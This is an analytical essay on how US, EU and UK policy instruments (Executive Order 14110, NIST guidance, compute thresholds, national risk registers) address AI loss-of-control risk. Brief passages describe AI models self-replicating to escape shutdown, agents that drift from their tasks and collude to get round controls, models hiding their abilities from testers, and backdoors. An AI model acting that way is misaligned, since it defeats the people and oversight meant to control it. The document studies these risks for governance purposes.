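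Self-replication means that a model copies itself onto other machines. It is one of the clearest ways people might lose the ability to switch a system off, since shutting down one computer would leave the copies running. A company that had tested for this and found something would have had to tell the government. The order set the same deadline, 28 January 2024, and the same receiving department for this danger as for the other two.

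However, the duty covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run. The same was true for biology and hacking, but those dangers also had separate studies and reports. Nobody was assigned to assess what the self-replication results meant or to tell the president. Because the initial trigger for reporting was the amount of computing used in training, officials never had to judge whether a given model could evade control.

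The list of four subjects was also temporary. Once NIST had written its guidelines, companies would report the results of tests based on them, so the guidelines would determine whether companies still had to report on self-replication.

### Guidelines about misuse

The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration set up inside NIST in 2023, was given the job of writing these guidelines. The second draft of one set, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, was open for public comment until 15 March 2025 and describes its recommendations as voluntary. The draft's notes quote the order's definition, including the words about evading human control, and cite the instruction to write red-teaming guidelines. But misuse implies a person who misuses something, so a model that deceived a well-meaning operator would fit the order's definition and still fall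 outside the draft's subject.

The draft left out other subjects besides control. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the institute's decision to state the limited scope more clearly, but pointed out that the draft did not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination either (CDT, 2025). The institute writes guidance on one subject at a time, so it has not necessarily dismissed the subjects it left out.

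Comments from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2025), a think tank, show how people tried to fit the control danger into the draft. IST described AI agents that start with authorised work, change themselves, drift from their intended task and perhaps collude with other agents to get round controls. It suggested that this might fit best under the draft's sixth objective, "Monitor and respond to misuse". Nobody in that scenario is misusing anything, but the draft had no closer heading. If NIST had accepted the suggestion, the danger would have entered federal guidance in a category that left out its most important feature.

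### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden had also asked his advisers to draft a national security memorandum on AI, which he signed on 24 October 2024. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) says that AI risks include accidents as well as deliberate misuse, and recognises that harm could come "even without malicious intent".

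Unlike the order, the memorandum gave a named body, the AI Safety Institute, the job of testing for something close to loss of control. The institute became the main government contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. It would assess risks including "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy", and others as appropriate. Within 180 days it was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development and deployment of other models with dangerous capabilities.

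The institute also had to report to the president within 270 days, and at least once a year after that, on what its assessments had found and how adequate the testing methods were. On this evidence, the expectation that the control danger had no office, deadline or report of its own was wrong about the memorandum. It was right about the order only if "of its own" means devoted to that danger alone.

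Autonomy differs somewhat from evading control. An agent can work for many hours without help while its operators can still stop it, and a less independent model could deceive its operators in a single answer. A test for autonomous malicious behaviour would catch some of the cases the 2023 definition was meant to cover but miss others, such as a model that hides its abilities from its testers.

The rest of the memorandum treats the dangers less equally. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could worsen cyberattacks, and the Energy Department had the same time to develop such tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Three bodies, including the institute, had 210 days to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. No agency had to develop a classified test for autonomy.

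The guidance that the institute was to write within 180 days had a similar gap. It had to explain how developers should measure capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons and to automated cyberattacks, but not how they should measure autonomy. The order lists research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, among the topics that agencies' work "may include", and sets no deadline for it.

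The memorandum gives a reason for this division of labour. Other agencies were to run classified tests "in appropriate areas of expertise". The National Security Agency knew about hacking and the Energy Department about warheads. No agency had comparable experience with AI systems that escape supervision, so assigning tests by expertise would leave that danger with the newest and most general office.

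None of the testing deadlines arrived while Biden was president. The earliest fell on 21 February 2025, a month after he left office.

### After the change of president

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later. The revocation ended the presidential instruction for Commerce to ask companies about self-replication, along with the other departments' tasks under the order.

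In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new responsibilities. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a congressional hearing, CAISI would remain the main contact for companies and would evaluate national security risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Eight months earlier Biden had listed the same three risks in the same order, followed by system autonomy, which Lutnick's list left out.

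The words "such as" mean that CAISI could still test for autonomy if its staff wished. Even so, the omission is probably the clearest evidence for the legibility explanation in these documents. A new administration cut a list of four risks to three, and the one it dropped was the only one without an established government specialism behind it. Lutnick could do this by announcement because the centre, unlike the controls on dangerous pathogens, had no statute of its own. In 2024 the House Science Committee had approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorised a similar centre, but the bill had not become law.

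The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, put CAISI in charge of evaluating weapons and hacking risks, working with other agencies with "relevant expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks" (the extra E stands for explosives). On biology, the plan recommended that officials enforce the DNA screening rules instead of relying on institutions to vouch for themselves, and that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. On hacking, it recommended creating a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI-related security threats, and updating existing cyber incident playbooks to take account of AI.

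Control appears in a different part of the plan, under research. The plan recommends a programme on interpretability, AI control systems and resistance to adversarial attack. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would lead it, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan also suggests making these subjects a priority in the next national research strategy, and holding a hackathon where academics would test AI systems for transparency, "use control" and security flaws.

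The plan's stated reason is usefulness. Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so its behaviour is hard to predict and the model is hard to use in defence. This is a problem for the military whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. The House Science Committee describes AI control more directly as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control", which is closer to Biden's third example. The plan doesn't mention deception by American models or the possibility that people might be unable to stop them.

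Some advocates of AI safety were pleased anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) treated the research as central to the plan and called the opacity of AI models a serious national security risk. The motive may matter little to the science, since a method that explains why a model recommended the wrong target could also reveal that it was concealing something. But the motive affects what officials ask for, because a programme meant to make AI dependable enough for soldiers would count as a success before anyone knew whether a much more capable system would resist being shut down.

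We can infer little from the lack of a deadline for this research, because the plan set none for weapons or hacking either, and the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025) describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. The important difference is that officials would test current models for weapons and hacking dangers, while for control they would fund research that might make such tests possible.

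The one exception fits the legibility explanation well. The plan also directs CAISI to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in AI systems from adversary countries. A backdoor is a hidden instruction that makes a system behave differently when something triggers it. Until then, the model may seem obedient, much like a model that deceives its supervisors for reasons of its own. If a foreign government might have caused the hidden behaviour, officials had somebody to hold responsible and agencies that already dealt with foreign threats.

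### Two ways to read the gap

One reading is that officials assigned each agency the dangers it knew how to handle. Biden's memorandum and Trump's plan support this fairly directly, since both allocate tests according to existing expertise. This reading also explains why clinical errors received a programme in 2023 and why autonomy was the danger missing from Lutnick's list.

The drafters may instead have been right to leave control to researchers, because there was little they could usefully order. In March 2025, IST called AI control "an emerging, and as yet underdeveloped, area of research". A regulator who wanted to set a limit in 2023 would have had no accepted quantity to limit, and developers might have spent years satisfying a poor measure. Even the better-understood dangers were hard to measure. In its comments on the first draft of the misuse guidelines, the Software & Information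 Industry Association (SIIA) asked the institute to acknowledge the limits of existing methods and to label its recommendations "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer.

This reading explains well why there were no binding standards on control, but much less convincingly why there was no study. Biden often ordered studies of subjects that were not well understood. The Defense Department had to commission one on AI and biosecurity within 120 days. Commerce had 240 days to report on methods of detecting and labelling AI-generated images and text, including methods that nobody had yet developed. Biden could likewise have asked the National Academies or NIST to survey ways of detecting deception in AI models.

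The 2023 order did not really leave control to researchers either, because it did not specifically tell anyone to research it. It did call for research on other young technologies, and gave the National Science Foundation 120 days to fund a research network on tools that protect privacy. The Trump administration's 2025 plan came closer to leaving control to researchers, since it named a lead agency and two partners for control research. In this one respect, it offered more than Biden's order had, at least on paper.

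The two readings also lead to different predictions as the science improves. If immature science were the main obstacle, official testing should expand once researchers have better methods. This seemed to be happening between October 2023 and October 2024, when a phrase in a definition became a test that a named office had to attempt. But in June 2025 the list became shorter, although AI agents had become more capable and researchers had had more time to study them. The new administration was hostile to much of Biden's AI policy, which may explain why it reviewed the list at all. That hostility does not explain why cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons stayed on the list, but the existence of agencies with long experience of those dangers does.

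## Compute thresholds: counting operations in place of measuring danger

Biden's 2023 order described dual-use models in words, but a company lawyer could not tell from a phrase like "high levels of performance" whether the company had to report a particular model, so the drafters added a number. Until the Commerce Department settled on better conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total number used to train a model is its training compute.

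Compute thresholds are the closest thing in AI policy to Scott's land map. Officials cannot tell what a model might do by looking at it, so they record a company and a number of operations, much as the tax collector recorded a plot, its holder and the tax owed. Biden also introduced something like a land register, requiring anyone who had, was acquiring or was building a large computing cluster to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how much computing power it had. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

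The land map was in one respect a better instrument than the compute threshold, because a field's area is more closely related to what it can grow than training compute is to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a model's capabilities are an imperfect guide to the risk it poses, and that training compute is an even less direct one.

### Why computing power suits an administration

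Four months after the order, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of why governments should count compute, based on four properties. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Governments can withhold chips, which are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Developers can measure and report how much computing they use, and others can check it. Finally, a few companies dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits, so a government has few firms to deal with.

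The paper argues that these properties could let governments see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and enforce rules. An appendix compares compute with uranium.

All four properties concern how easily officials can govern compute, not how closely it tracks harm. Sastry and colleagues discuss the weak link between compute and harm among the limits of the approach. Better algorithms and hardware weaken the control that officials gain from counting, and some narrow models have dangerous capabilities but need little compute. Sastry and colleagues recommend using compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, and reviewing the controls periodically.

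The threshold complicates the legibility explanation. Governments had no tradition of regulating software by the amount of computation used to build it, yet the White House adopted this measure less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials can evidently create a new category quickly when it is based on something easy to count. However, this category covers large models in general and does not identify any particular danger.

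### The thresholds in force and in draft

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked in 2025) | 10^26 operations | the developer reports to the Commerce Department |
| Same order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 operations | the same |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 operations | the law presumes the model poses "systemic risk", and extra duties follow |
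| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | 10^23 operations, if the model generates language, images or video | the model normally counts as general-purpose, with lighter duties |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | 10^26 operations | the developer has transparency and reporting duties, which are heavier for large companies |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | similar duties |

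The biological threshold was a thousandth of the general one, and it was the only threshold in Biden's order specific to a type of model. The order reused the general number for hacking. Until the Commerce Department decided otherwise, cloud providers would treat a foreign customer's model as potentially useful for cyberattacks if it took more than 10^26 operations to train on a cluster of the size described above. The order set no separate threshold for evasion of human control. The drafters could set one for biology because biological models are recognisable from their training data, but nobody has identified a kind of data that distinguishes models likely to evade control.

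In Europe, the lower threshold determines whether a model falls under the general-purpose rules. The Commission's working paper proposed 10^22 operations, and the final guidelines raised this to 10^23, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. Even so, The Stack reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how developers train models, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be.

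### What it takes to reach 10^26

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on 33,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, which is widely used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose they average 35 per cent of that speed.

33,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 operations

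The same machines would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold in ten days, the 10^23 mark in less than two and a half hours, and the draft figure of 10^22 in about 14 minutes. Assuming for illustration that a chip rents for $2 an hour, the full run would cost about $160 million, the ten-day run $16 million and the 10^23 run about $160,000. The American threshold was therefore out of reach for nearly every university and start-up, but a modestly funded company could exceed the EU's 10^23 mark.

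*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes this hardware-based method and another based on a model's parameters. For a standard language model, the second method usually relies on a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. By this rule, a model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The rule works less well for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

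The operation count is less exact than it looks. An inspector who knew the number of chips but had to guess how busy they were could place the same training run on either side of the threshold. The count would be about 8.6 × 10^25 operations if the chips ran at 30 per cent of maximum speed, and 1.4 × 10^26 at 50 per cent. The count also depends on the number format. Many chips perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit kind, so a developer could double the count without training a better model.

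### How the count drifts from the danger

European legislators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations, below Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, the leading model at the time. Models trained with more compute were then generally more capable, but by 2025 this was less reliable. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI doesn't publish its compute totals.

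Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI allocating its compute differently. Developers first train a model to predict text, which traditionally took nearly all the compute. They then adjust the model in a second stage, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. From late 2024, they found that expanding the second stage improved performance with far less compute than expanding the first. Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again, so GPT-5 shows that the ranking can reverse, but not that compute has stopped mattering.

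Efficiency gains have a slower and steadier effect. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months over the previous decade. At that pace, by around the start of 2026 developers could use 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's threshold, to match a model that had needed 10^26 when Biden signed the order.

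Training compute leaves out the computing a model does after training. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and their results improve when users allow them to do more of it, but the training compute figure stays the same however long they work. It also stays the same when an operator gives the model access to a company's network or runs ten thousand copies at once, though both would matter a great deal if the model began to act against instructions. The EU can take some of this into account, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on grounds that include its users, scalability and access to tools.

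A model can also fall below a general threshold because it is specialised. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold, but ten times the one Biden set for biology. The paper argues that the Commission could still designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model because of its state-of-the-art capability. Someone would first have to examine what the model can do, and officials had adopted the threshold partly to avoid doing this for every model.

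### A cheap filter or a measure of danger

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these points. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the thresholds as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training it, but nobody can test the model's capabilities until it exists. Outsiders can check the compute figure, and developers with small budgets avoid the paperwork. The recitals of the AI Act, which explain the law, use the same reasoning. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the recitals state that developers allocate computing resources in advance, so a company should know that it will cross the threshold before it does.

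*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives ease of identification as the main reason legislators use compute thresholds, and proposes ways to close gaps that developers might exploit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute, and praises both the American order and the EU law for mainly avoiding this.

That praise fits the American order better than the EU law. Biden's order required developers of models above its threshold to send information to the government. The EU law requires more. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but the duties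 apply unless the Commission agrees. If a company does not contest the classification, the compute filter alone determines that it has these duties.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere had a commercial interest in lighter rules, though the GPT-5 case has since supported part of its argument. The Brussels think tank CERRE objects in *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* (2025) that a single number departs from the principle that a law should not favour one technology over another. It adds that thresholds may lock in particular technologies and business models, and may fail to capture the true level of risk.

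Any compute threshold also directs officials' attention to the companies with the most chips. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a safety bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million and trained with more than 10^26 operations. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a different law that uses the same 10^26 threshold and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The new law requires less of companies than the vetoed bill did, which may explain why he accepted a threshold he had criticised.

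Focusing on large developers is reasonable while they build the most capable models, but it becomes a weakness when a smaller firm starts from somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could spend 3 × 10^24 operations improving a model that had taken 10^25 without crossing that line. Since the second stage of training now yields large gains for modest amounts of computing, a third is a generous allowance. A developer may avoid the duties just by choosing the most efficient method, whereas Scott's French householders had to brick up windows to lower their tax.

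### Attempts to revise the numbers

The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without reopening the law. France asked for an urgent review, according to MLex, a news service that covers regulation. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent advocate of AI safety, also supported a revision. In October 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and experts.

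The Commission has been slow to decide on a change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that kept the threshold review among the year's priorities but moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. If officials followed the note, they kept working on the number and postponed the harder question of what it represents. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

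The EU then amended the AI Act in July 2026 to delay its rules for high-risk systems, but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of those models. In October, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still gave 10^25 operations as the European threshold.

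Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would solve one problem and worsen another. Computing budgets have grown, so the current threshold covers more and more models that are far from the most advanced, and a higher one would exempt them. But better methods let developers build capable models with fewer operations, and a higher threshold would miss more of these. The Act makes the choice harder by defining the capabilities that matter relative to the most advanced models. As those models improve, an older model may drop out of the category even though it can do as much harm as before.

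Researchers working for the Commission have proposed measures to supplement or replace the count. Another report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would combine scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability measure, using a statistical method that finds the few dimensions along which models differ most. This measure would be closer to what the law targets, but regulators could calculate it only after training, and a high score would not show whether people could control the model. A further study proposes measuring a model's reach. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes that this could bring more providers under the rules and would require regulators to learn to monitor harms such as bias and misinformation.

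In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, but had not finalised it when Trump revoked Biden's order. By then, probably no publicly released model had exceeded the threshold, although companies planning models above it would have had to report them. In January 2025 Biden's officials also used 10^26 to decide which unpublished models needed an export licence, but Trump's officials abandoned that rule in May. No general federal threshold replaced either rule, and the executive order of June 2026 turned to capability benchmarks from the National Security Agency. The count of operations remains in state law, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model.

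## National risk registers: rating a hazard that has never occurred

Many governments keep a national risk register, a list of the serious emergencies that could plausibly strike the country, with scores for how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. An entry gives a hazard two of the six features of legibility: a place on an official list and a department that has to plan for it.

### How officials score a risk

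The British government has published a national risk register since 2008. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (UK Government, 2026). The full assessment is classified, and officials leave some of its most sensitive risks out of the register.

Officials begin each entry with a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the scenario for an attack on the water supply, in which an attacker gets destructive malware into a water company's control systems, the company can no longer see or control its equipment, and a large population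 faces disruption that could take several months to repair.

Officials then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in a set period, and convert that percentage into a score from 1 to 5. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. The top score starts at only 25 per cent because, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains, all the risks assessed are fairly unlikely.

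Impact also runs from 1 to 5. Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, lost services and economic cost, and base the score mainly on the most severe consequences. Each risk has an owner, normally the department that leads the planning and the response. The 2026 edition contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, and local emergency planners use it to decide what to prepare for.

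The method needs an estimate of likelihood that is accurate to within a factor of about five, because each boundary between likelihood levels is about five times the one below it. If specialists' estimates for a hazard run from 0.1 to 10 per cent over five years, the range is too wide to fit in a single level.

| Score | Chance of the scenario | An estimate that would earn this score |
|---|---|---|
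| 1 | below 0.2% | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 2%, or 1 in 50 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 10%, or 1 in 10 |
| 5 | above 25% | none in this range |

The hazard could receive four of the five scores, depending on whose estimate officials believed. If they averaged the estimates, the score would still depend on the type of average. The ordinary average of 0.1 and 10 per cent is 5.05 per cent, which earns a 4. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, is 1 per cent (the square root of 0.1 × 10), on the border between 2 and 3.

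Officials would also have to choose the period over which to rate the likelihood of loss of control. No person intends the harm, which suggests the five-year period, but a system working against its operators looks more like an attacker, which suggests the two-year one. A 10 per cent chance spread evenly over five years is about a 4 per cent chance over two (1 − 0.9^(2/5) ≈ 0.041), so choosing two years instead of five would by itself lower the score from 4 to 3.

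### Where AI stands in the British documents

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported. In its 2026 guide, the government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that wear away at the economy, security or way of life over many years. The scored entries are acute risks, separate events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack.

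The government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the first *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which was published on 8 July 2025 and includes 26 risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science gave these risks no likelihood scores. They explain that probabilistic methods work less well for systemic and lasting problems, so they used workshops and scenarios about possible futures.

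The chapter on AI focuses on frontier models. It covers biased outputs, poisoned training data, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses and the market power of a few companies. A diagram connects AI to two acute risks, cyberattacks and CBRN attacks. The chapter warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but it never mentions loss of control. It lists the future of work and an AI arms race between countries as its long-term uncertainties. Ministers plan a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which could run until 2029.

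In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that officials keep every risk in the register under review, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios. He did not say whether the next national register would include them. The following week Kanishka Narayan, a minister in that department, wrote that the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including very rapid progress with "transformative impacts on society and national security".

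When the new edition appeared in July, the government's guide did not list loss of control among the additions. The science department does have the danger on its own register, but Jarvis gave no likelihood, impact score or scenario from that register, and a local planner cannot prepare from an entry without them. Health planners have more to work with, because the UK Health Security Agency published its own *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) to give more detail on the health risks in the national register.

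Classifying AI as a chronic risk helps keep loss of control out of the register. At each update, the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks make their risks worse. AI therefore appears in the register as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. This procedure would not identify an AI system that escapes its operators' control, because that is not a worse version of any existing entry.

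There is a case for treating AI as a chronic risk. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at RAND, told a panel that AI "might be a slow-moving catastrophe", according to RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024). He was worried about harms that build up gradually, like those of climate change, and an emergency plan would be little use against them. But a model that copied itself onto outside servers would need a response within hours or days. Officials could classify gradual harms from AI as chronic risks and sudden ones as acute, as they already do with climate change and heatwaves.

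The British register includes some hazards that have never happened. One of its most serious entries is "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified. Officials gave it the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent, and assumed that up to half the population might fall ill. They could rate it because many pandemics have happened and an unknown pathogen belongs to a familiar class. Several of the 2026 changes also followed recent events. Defence Online (2026) reports seven new risks. Among these, the government based "digital resilience failure" on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 and the water scenario on reported attacks against water companies.

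The public register is not conclusive evidence of what British officials think about loss of control, because the classified assessment may include an entry on it. A secret entry would still do little to help the councils, companies and charities for whom the government writes the public version.

### What happens when experts supply the number

Australia has no national risk assessment, so researchers there applied the British method to AI. They asked 64 specialists in AI and governance about five threats and described the results in *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025). The specialists put the chance of harm from loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent over five years, a score of 4 on the British scale. The researchers concluded that the danger was comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence.

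The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two likelihoods describe different events. The 10 to 20 per cent is the chance of an incident that kills more than nine people or costs more than A$20 million, whereas British officials estimate the likelihood of the worst-case scenario itself. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission from Good Ancestors, the advocacy charity behind the survey, reports that the specialists judged possible severity separately. Their median answer was "catastrophic", meaning more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses. If, for illustration, one in five loss-of-control incidents became catastrophic, the comparable chance would be 2 to 4 per cent, and the score would be 3.

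The results of a larger survey by MIT researchers are hard to interpret for another reason. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see how the group answered and may then revise. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent, a figure few people who work on AI risk would accept. The kinds of risk probably overlap a good deal, and the bar for catastrophe is lower than the word suggests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper behind the survey, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples, and Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion.

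These surveys show that many specialists think the danger is far from negligible. But they are not precise enough for a register, and officials who relied on them would be basing their scores on opinions about an event that nobody has observed.

### The American law and the RAND assessment

In the United States, Congress put AI on a list of potential catastrophes surprisingly early. It passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The Act told the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes its definition, which covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. The assessment was to cover six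 hazards:

- AI
- asteroid and comet impacts
- sudden and severe climate change
- nuclear war
- severe pandemics
- supervolcanoes

This counts against the legibility explanation. AI had almost none of the six features in 2022, yet legislators named it in a binding text and gave two officials a duty concerning it. They may have found this easy because the duty was only to study the danger. The duty also fell to an emergency agency that already had a procedure for catastrophes, and adding one more hazard to a general list of disasters is simple.

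*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives frequencies for asteroids and supervolcanoes but not for AI. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned it from a research centre that RAND runs for the department. The frequencies can be converted into the five-year chances that a British official would use, but they apply to the whole world, not to one country.

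| Hazard | Estimated frequency | Chance in five years | British score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 m across, able to devastate a city | once in 100 years | 4.9% | 3 |
| Asteroid about 300 m across, able to devastate a country | once in 100,000 years | 0.005% | 1 |
| Asteroid about 3,000 m across, with global effects | once in 10 million years | 0.00005% | 1 |
| Supervolcano eruption | once in 15,000 years | 0.03% | 1 |
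| AI catastrophe | "deeply uncertain" | none given | none |

For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modelling to make up for the gap. They thought the most significant consequences might be that AI worsens other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, destabilises society, or disempowers people. Disempowerment is close to loss of control, and they could record it because one of their four categories of consequence, reduced human capability, does not depend on counting deaths.

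They gave two reasons for not basing the assessment mainly on probabilities. Evidence is thin for many of the hazards, and because AI is entirely new, they would have had low confidence in any probability, even one from a structured survey of experts. The six hazards also arise from such different processes that a single scale would, in their view, hide more than it revealed. Instead, they asked the same questions about each hazard: how it might unfold, what effects it would have, what could be done about it and how good the evidence was. They warned readers not to mistake low confidence for low probability.

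The probability of nuclear war was also hard to estimate. Willis and colleagues report estimates for this century that range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. Spread evenly over a hundred years, an 80 per cent risk is about 8 per cent in any five, so these estimates would also run from 1 to 4 on the British scale. Yet British officials included a nuclear miscalculation between other countries in their register and scored it. This scenario is narrower than global nuclear war, but its inclusion shows that disagreement about probability need not keep a hazard off a register.

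AI differed more clearly from the other hazards when RAND's researchers considered remedies. They listed ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely, such as pausing development until safety protocols exist, and ways to interrupt one, such as keeping the ability to roll a system back. They wrote that the response and recovery category was not applicable because it was uncertain how a catastrophe would unfold. They could still suggest warnings and evacuations for a supervolcano, which nobody can prevent. FEMA's main work is response and recovery, so the assessment left the agency with very little to do about AI.

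RAND's researchers advised governments to draw up plans where the evidence is adequate and to fund research where it is not. Scott's foresters would probably have accepted that rule, which would leave a poorly measured danger without a plan for as long as it stayed poorly measured. The researchers saw this problem and warned against looking for solutions only where evidence is easy to find. They also recommended testing strategies against many scenarios when uncertainty cannot be resolved.

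### Hazards with a physical model

Nobody has seen a three-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth, and no government has a recovery plan from a previous impact, but astronomers can count the objects, calculate their orbits and work out how much energy a collision would release. The energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. A rocky object 30 metres across, with a density of 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre, has a mass of about 42 million kilograms. At 20 kilometres a second it carries about 8.5 × 10^15 joules, equivalent to two million tonnes of TNT. Mass grows with the cube of the width, so an object ten times as wide carries a thousand times the energy at the same density and speed. Geologists can check these estimates against old craters.

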